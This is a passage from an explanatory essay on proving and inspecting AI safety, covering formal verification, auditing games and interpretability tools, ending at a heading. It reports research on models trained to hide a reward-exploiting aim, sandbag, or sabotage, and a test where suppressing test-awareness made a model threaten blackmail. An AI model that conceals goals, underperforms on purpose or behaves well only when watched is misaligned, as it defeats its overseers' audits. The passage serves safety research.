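Someone who knows nothing about how a network works may have to check it case by case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) examines how much understanding a network helps, using one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. A verifier can find the network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Suppose a researcher then discovers that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. The verifier can check the weighting on only 4,096 pairs of numbers and check the copying separately, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of an exact figure. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to proofs that required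 less computation. The guaranteed minimum also showed how good the understanding was, because an explanation that fits the network poorly gives a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats the method as a way to grade explanations produced by other means.

Going further is hard mainly because any neat explanation describes a real network only approximately. A worst-case proof must assume that all the small deviations push in the harmful direction, and over many steps these allowances add up until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, as the Alignment Research Center does in its work on rare outputs. The networks Gross and colleagues studied also lacked the layers that do much of the calculation in a normal transformer.

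Even so, the experiment gives opacity a fairly precise meaning. A network is opaque to the extent that nobody can prove things about it with much less computation than trying every input would take. Research can change how opaque a network is in this sense.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the missing specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a research programme aimed at proofs about AI systems in the real world. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The verifier could check each plan the AI proposes, so people might not have to interpret the network. The paper argues that developers should bear the burden of demonstrating such guarantees above certain levels of risk or capability.

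Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can supply the world model and the specification. To prove that a new molecule will not poison people, for instance, a verifier would need an accurate model of human biology. If the model left out one enzyme, the molecule could poison people despite a valid proof. The approach is more promising for systems such as electricity grids, which engineers can already model well.

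A different objection, that proofs take too much expert labour, has become much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that no input would cause a crash, under certain conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They do not rule out other bugs. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной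 верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A small, trusted program checks every line, so accepting the proof does not require trusting Claude.

Google DeepMind did something similar for the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people still have to trust.

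These projects could state exactly what they wanted to prove, such as that a program does not crash or that a decompression program follows the published standard for its file format. Nobody has written a comparable specification for "does no serious harm". An accurate explanation of how a pesticide attacks the nervous system could help a doctor or a poisoner, so whether it causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A developer could define harm as whatever a second AI model classifies as harmful, but then the guarantee would be only as good as the second model, which is opaque too.

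Making proofs easier to construct does not solve this problem. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling the system. No proof can guarantee that a formal statement captures what people meant by it, as Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* points out, so somebody has to compare the two by hand. Ordinary software also has rules that nobody wrote down, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools rarely detect violations of them. Almost everything people mean by safety in a general-purpose model is an unwritten rule of this kind.

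### What proofs can support

The mathematics supports the claim that nobody can currently prove a large model safe, but it does not show that nobody ever could. Developers cannot treat recent progress in software verification as evidence about their models' behaviour. They could prove that the program running a model multiplies every number correctly, and the model might still give dangerous advice.

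Proofs are already useful where the network is small and its job is narrow, as with ACAS Xu. They can also let people trust an opaque model's work without having to trust the model, as when Claude writes a proof that a simple program can check. Proofs can also cover the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a program that requires a person's approval. Engineers could try to prove that no sequence of outputs from the model gets a payment through without that approval. Such a proof would hold even if the model had a hidden trigger, however rare, because it assumes nothing about what the model will do. It would not help if the person approved a fraudulent payment, or if the model's text was itself harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon.

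## Experiments: can inspectors find a flaw they know might be there?

Even if nobody can prove that a model is safe, its developer can have people or programs inspect it. The value of a clean inspection depends on how often inspectors miss a flaw. Nobody can count the misses for an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of its flaws. Researchers therefore use an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can score the others. The miss rate is the share of flawed models that inspectors pass as sound. Some games also include sound models so that researchers can count false alarms.

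### A model with a secret aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of writing whatever a reward model would score highly. A reward model is an automated grader that rates replies during training. Real reward models have biases, and a language model that exploits them scores higher at the user's expense.

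*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers instilled the aim. They first trained the model on invented documents about an invented Oxford University paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then used example replies and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of the preferences and hide that it was doing so.

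They left out five preferences to check whether the model had learned a general aim or only 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler second training stage. Their model also began to exploit the preferences left out of that stage, which suggests a general aim.

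*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger experiment, reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its aim. The teams' tools included a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into features that people can often label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that access to the training data was crucial. Questioning the model revealed less. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward-model biases when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% did when it continued a third-person description of an oddly behaving assistant. In the Llama replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the researchers trained the model not to reveal its aim.

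Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four examined the same model with the same flaw. The result shows that skilled people can find this kind of flaw, but it is weak evidence of how often they would find a different one. The teams also can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an AI agent replay the game, starting afresh each time. It had chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent found the aim in only 13% of runs. One weakness was that it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. However, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training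 data included the invented documents. It may have worked mainly as a roundabout way of searching them.

That matters for auditors outside the company, who may not have the training data, and for any fault that no particular document caused.

### Finding the aim without the training data

Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to audit models without their training data. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description, so descriptions that preserve more information score better. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor playing the same game with this tool and no training data found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model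 to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one that described this as a known reward-model bias.

This is real progress, although the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers also attached the tool to a layer of the network where earlier work had already located the idea of reward-model bias, and an ordinary auditor would lack that help. When they tried a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not the aim behind them.

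Auditors who could search the first-stage training data often found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them further. Auditors with all the training data did worse than those with only the first stage, because they assumed the flaw came from later training and mostly searched there.

### Questioning compared with looking inside

*AuditBench* covers many more flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating other people normally. They trained each behaviour in using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model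 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was correct.

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool has fixed | 51.6% |
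| Chat, plus altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only by prompting the model, though in unusual ways and with prompts written by a second AI system. Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

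One reason is that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool hindered the investigator because altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead of the real ones.

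How the researchers planted the flaw mattered at least as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Newer tools have changed the comparison. *AuditBench*'s honesty tool found 35% to 39% of the behaviours that came from documents, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91% for a better-built version, which is about as good as the best questioning tool on the same kinds of model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own behaviour when asked. With the add-on,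 the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs across all 56 models, against 53% with the next-best tool they compared. The Llama copy of the 2025 model admitted to 16 of its 52 preferences with the add-on and 2 without it, but never stated the aim that connected them.

It is too early to say whether looking inside a model works better or worse than questioning it. A low detection rate may be due to a poorly built tool or a weak investigator, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models.

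### False alarms

*AuditBench* allowed the investigator ten guesses, nine of which could be wrong without penalty. Every model had a planted flaw, so the experiment did not test whether the investigator could correctly clear a sound one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could hide a dangerous skill. Inspectors from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners spent 160 person-hours examining five models, two of which were sandbagging. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three sound models, which had odd but harmless habits that the team preparing the models had added as decoys. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, the inspectors classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues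 note that so few models and a single team of inspectors can't establish a detection rate.

False alarms occur even without decoys. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted flaw. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded only 8% of the time that there was no hidden quirk. Under two other sets of instructions, it reached that conclusion about half the time. Usually it accused the model of something vague, such as wanting to keep users engaged.

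Anthropic had a better result when it tested a light version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that were not saboteurs. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but omitted it when summarising thousands of conversations.

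This test was easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and small, because there were only three of them. An audit that missed 63% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, so by the standard used for the rule of three, the result rules out only miss rates above 63%.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A miss rate from planted flaws is useful for real models only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. There are several reasons to doubt that, some suggesting that natural flaws are harder to find and others that they are easier.

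Deliberately planting a flaw may make it too easy to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, and adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk appeared about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied greatly by method. The tools often did worse when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. They did much worse when a fresh model learned the quirk from another model's replies.

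But crude planting can also make a flaw harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of those models and found that planting had damaged some of them in other ways. One tool, which translates activations into the words they most resemble, worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. In some cases, there may have been little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 13 *AuditBench* models checked, only 7 clearly showed the intended behaviour.

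Many tools also depend on comparing a model with an earlier version that lacks the flaw, but there may be no such version if the flaw was there from the start. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. Their add-on got the model to report a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the behaviour was new to the model, but in 8% to 10% when it was already present in the model on which they trained the add-on.

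*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on natural behaviour. The researchers collected thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, usually misread a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", but almost never did when they were named "a" and "b". An AI predictor had to judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that had helped in auditing games, including natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation. The predictor already knew what the odd behaviour was, so this didn't test whether the tools can find an unknown flaw, but it shows that tools that help with planted flaws don't necessarily help with natural behaviour.

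Refining the design cannot remove two other limits. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and they tell the inspectors that a flaw is likely, which real inspectors don't know. More capable models may also recognise an audit and behave well during it, which Treutlein and colleagues say their test did not cover.

### What a passed audit is worth

Take the earlier observer who puts the chance of a hidden hazard at 10%. Suppose an audit misses 42% of flawed models, as the best questioning tool did on *AuditBench*, and never accuses a sound one. If the model passes, the chance of a hazard falls to

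(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 4.5%.

With the 78% miss rate for *AuditBench*'s hardest models, the probability that a model is flawed falls only to 8% after it passes the audit. False alarms also make a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound. If the audit misses 42% of flawed models but also flags half of the sound ones, that probability is 8.5%, because sound models pass only slightly more often than flawed ones.

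Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect because the misses are not independent. If they were, two audits with a 42% miss rate would together miss about 18%. With ordinary chat, the *AuditBench* investigator discovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Adding a different tool helps more. Given transcripts from an automated tester called Petri, the investigator found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 runs, although it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37.

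Inspectors in these experiments found hidden aims and behaviours in models that nobody can fully read, which counts against the strongest form of the argument from opacity, that inspection is useless. They sometimes succeeded only because they had access to the weights and training data, which is a reason to give outside auditors the same access. But a developer whose inspectors found nothing has weak evidence of safety unless it knows how often they miss flaws of the relevant kind. When inspectors do find a flaw, other people can check it by trying the prompts that trigger it, however often the inspectors miss others.

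## How much of a network can be read today

The tools in those auditing games can read parts of a network, and how much they can read matters for the first step of the argument from opacity, which is that no one can fully read what a model has learned. In October 2026 one researcher estimated that about 90% of the smallest working parts of a language model have one main job that people can identify. Another thought that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

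### Neurons, features and superposition

Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs. The weights correspond to the program, and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory. Someone who has only the compiled program must work out what its variables stand for before they can follow its logic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same for a network.

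Neurons, the simple units in a network's layers, are the obvious candidates for variables. A neuron in a language model calculates one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running list of numbers that later layers use. A feature is the network's representation of a concept, such as "car", and a circuit is a group of neurons or features that together carry out part of a calculation.

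Reading a network would be fairly simple if every neuron represented one feature. But researchers have found neurons, which they call polysemantic, that seem to represent several unrelated features. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across several of them. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, with these patterns of activation:

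- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poem: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pattern, number by number, and adds the results. If the activations are (1, 0), cat scores 1, while car and poem score −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and cat and car each score only about 0.5. The scheme works well as long as features rarely appear together. But a researcher who watched only the first neuron would see it react to all three features and could not tell what it was for.

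*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, so finding such neurons does not prove that the network uses it. The distinction became important in 2026.

### Tools for separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. It converts one layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in which each position should represent one feature. Given (0.5, 0.87), a perfect autoencoder would output 1 for cat, 1 for car and 0 for poem. Sparse autoencoders learn by reconstructing the original activations from as few features as possible. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

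The activations that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds are never exact. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) observed that substituting them in a single layer usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was easy to miss in the usual scores, because an autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might increase the model's prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit.

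Circuit tracing produces a diagram of which features or neurons in a model influenced which others as it produced a particular reply to a prompt. Researchers often built these diagrams from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on the first model's internal activity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons describe the calculation just as compactly, which suggests that researchers may not need the second model. Each diagram explains only one reply, so it does not show what the model would do with a different prompt.

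Natural language autoencoders, the newest tools in the auditing games, describe an activation in ordinary words. Even a description good enough to rebuild the activation can contain mistakes. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and that the describing model may invent the reasoning that inspectors want to monitor.

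### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of models. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, from September 2025, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand enough of the messy details to give the robust guarantees some people want.

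That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work directly on practical safety problems, using the simplest method for each. Near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach, and the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. In one Anthropic audit, for example, researchers uncovered misbehaviour by suppressing a model's internal signs that it was being tested.

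The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations and how few features they needed. In hindsight, the team could not say what a better score meant. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had predicted that a detector using a few sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. They concluded that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves unless they test their tools on such tasks.

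Some researchers disliked the change. One reader replied that people can rarely plan major discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability tools have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding.

Nanda and colleagues' judgement supports the first step of the argument from opacity, since a team with every reason to want full understanding decided that such understanding was not close. They did not say that it is impossible, and they did not want others to stop pursuing it. A tool that finds one fault is valuable, but it does not show what else the network contains.

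### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. It takes the activations from one layer of the model at one point in a text and produces a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, either next or later.

A language model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer for each token, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed table called W converts the list into a score for every possible next token. If h is the list at some earlier layer, the lens calculates

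scores = W × J × h

leaving out a rescaling step. J is a table of slopes, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. It records how much each number in the final list changes when someone nudges each number in h. The researchers calculate these slopes for 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later tokens, and take the average.

Suppose h contained only one number, and raising it by 0.01 raised the final score for "spider" by 0.03 in one prompt, 0.02 in a second and 0.01 in a third. The slopes are 3, 2 and 1, so the average is 2. If h is 4 in a new prompt, the lens gives "spider" a score of 4 × 2 = 8. Averaging picks out activations that tend to make the model say "spider" across contexts rather than in only one.

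Anthropic uses the term J-space for the part of an activation that can be built from a few of these word patterns, usually no more than 25. To find out whether this part affects the model's answers or merely reflects them, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby".

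They then recorded the activations for many concepts and split each into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically made up 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's J-space part put that concept's word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, adjusted to the same strength, did so in only 5%.

The same method worked on intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, replacing the model's representation of "France" with "China" changed all four answers to match. Many different calculations therefore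 use the same representation. Anthropic compares this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes.

The lens can also reveal signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one staged scenario, an AI email assistant could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such activation patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that evaluation awareness accounted for some of its good behaviour, although suppressing activations may also disturb a model in other ways.

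This is strong evidence that inspectors can read some of a model's unspoken reasoning, because when the researchers changed what they had read, the answers changed as predicted. But the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. When the researchers removed its contents, the model lost almost all of its ability to reason in multiple steps, but it still wrote fluently, classified the mood of texts and found facts in them about as well as before. In another experiment, they changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish.

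An inspector who relied on the lens could therefore miss a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic enough to run without the J-space. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he found that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both. He also retrained the image model in which researchers had found many of the confusing neurons, with ordinary design improvements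 but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version.

Cammarata thinks that in most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions, the later functions grew out of earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these functions were unrelated.

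His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

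The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the unit of counting all changed. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the figure a rough pointer, which he kept because early reviewers wanted a number.

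Another danger is that a clever observer can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron will do next. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applied this test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons.

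They first checked how many activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so the model can apparently predict almost as well with only the strongest 7.8%. That leaves an inspector far fewer activations to examine. But loss is an average over ordinary text, and a hidden trigger could affect as few as one text in a million. If the same cut ruined the model's predictions on those texts, raising the loss there from 2 to 20, the average would rise by less than 0.001%, and nobody would notice.

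AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by experimenting on it. A second AI model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. Given the description "fires on Colorado", a model can distinguish a passage about Denver from a soup recipe even if the neuron actually fires on mentions of any western state.

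In a harder test, the second model had to predict the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, measured the damage to the model, and then fed in the predicted activations, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This may be the most useful result for safety, because someone who can write a text that activates a suspicious neuron does not have to wait for its trigger to appear in use.

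Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and added the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

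*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image model, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than individual neurons did. This is a reason not to assume that neurons are the right unit for explaining every network, though Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an outdated design.

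### The critics

Goodfire has a commercial interest in how much of a network can be read. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying the company or partnering with it. But outsiders can check claims about open models, and one group soon did.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the test with weak activations to 23 open models. The Goodfire test had left alone one group of neurons that is always switched on. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although 12% would have been enough if the researchers had ranked all the neurons together. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number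 needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who read one neuron description per second would need 79 hours to get through a single token. AI agents could do it much faster, but then the inspection would depend on the agents.

*Media Monitor* summarises the best-known objections, which came from three researchers. One of them, Chris Potts of Stanford University, said that Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts has also defended the field against its doubters, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. His first objection has lost some force because Tigges and colleagues published their experiments a few weeks later. The second is harder to answer, since a list of labelled neurons does not show how they work together.

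Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. That fits his team's reasons for changing direction, which concerned the gap between partial and complete understanding more than whether neurons are a better unit than sparse autoencoder features.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whose work on rare outputs relies on the same hope of learning from a network's internals, went furthest. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so the figure is better read as a judgement of how much work remains than as a measurement.

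### How 90% and 0.01% can both be sincere

Cammarata's figure counts parts with an identifiable main job. Hilton's plausibly concerns the whole calculation. His colleague Michael Winer (2026) describes their organisation's demanding standard for understanding in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. To meet it, researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, and use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody had ever seen it do so. Labelling each neuron would be a start on that task.

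The two counts can differ widely even in a small network. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron in the first connects to every neuron in the second. It has 2,000 neurons and 1,000,000 connections. An inspector might be able to say what 1,800 of the neurons respond to (90%) but explain what only 100 of the connections do (0.01%). Neither researcher calculated his figure this way, but both figures could be true of the same network.

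In Olah's comparison, the inspector would know what most of the variables in a bank's program stand for, but not when the program transfers money. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts part of this. He says some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### What "nobody can inspect it" should now say

Researchers can inspect large models in part. They can identify what many of a model's neurons respond to, read some of the intermediate steps that do not appear in its output, and alter those steps to check that they have read them correctly. But nobody can yet follow enough of the calculation to show that a model contains no serious hazard.

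This version still supports the first step of the argument, but the percentage of a network that people can read is a poor measure of the risk. A hazard might need only a handful of neurons among the few per cent that nobody understands. It might also arise entirely from neurons that people understand. In the model that behaves well until 2032, for example, the danger could lie in the connection between a neuron that detects dates and another that helps to write payment instructions, even if both have accurate, harmless labels.

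Reading part of a network is more useful for finding hazards than for ruling them out. If the Jacobian lens shows "fraud" while a model writes ordinary code, inspectors have a reason to look further, even if they understand little of the rest of the network. But a hazard may still be present when the lens shows nothing suspicious, because it may be in a part of the network that inspectors can't read with the lens.

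People outside the leading companies also have less access to the models. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to company models whose designs are unpublished. Anthropic can use the Jacobian lens on Claude because it has the weights, but an outside inspector can use it only on open models. When outsiders say that nobody can inspect a particular model, this may be partly because its owner denies them access.

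## What developers find when they inspect models before release

Companies can study their own models' internals in ways that outsiders cannot, and some publish part of what they find in system cards and risk reports. A system card describes a new model's abilities and safety tests at length, and a risk report argues how likely the model is to cause serious harm. Both are best read like medical case reports. A doctor's account of one patient can show that something happens, but not how often it happens in other patients, and the doctor decides what to leave out.

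### Why it matters whether a model suspects a test

Passing many tests reveals little about how a model will behave in real use if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may appear in the model's writing or only in its activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners in April, estimates that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. This suspicion was much more common in some scenarios, including threats to shut the model down, high-stakes work with little supervision, and the discovery of something unethical during a routine task. Suspicion that arose at random would do little damage, but these are situations in which a clean result would be especially valuable.

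Anthropic also compared its tests with real work. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, the researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, though the model mostly didn't mention it in its writing. In 465 real coding sessions inside the company, the rate was about 0.3%. Something about the test scenarios therefore seems to reveal that they are tests. However, coding is tamer than most of the scenarios, and the researchers note that real high-stakes work might also make the model suspect it is being tested.

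### Suppressing the suspicion

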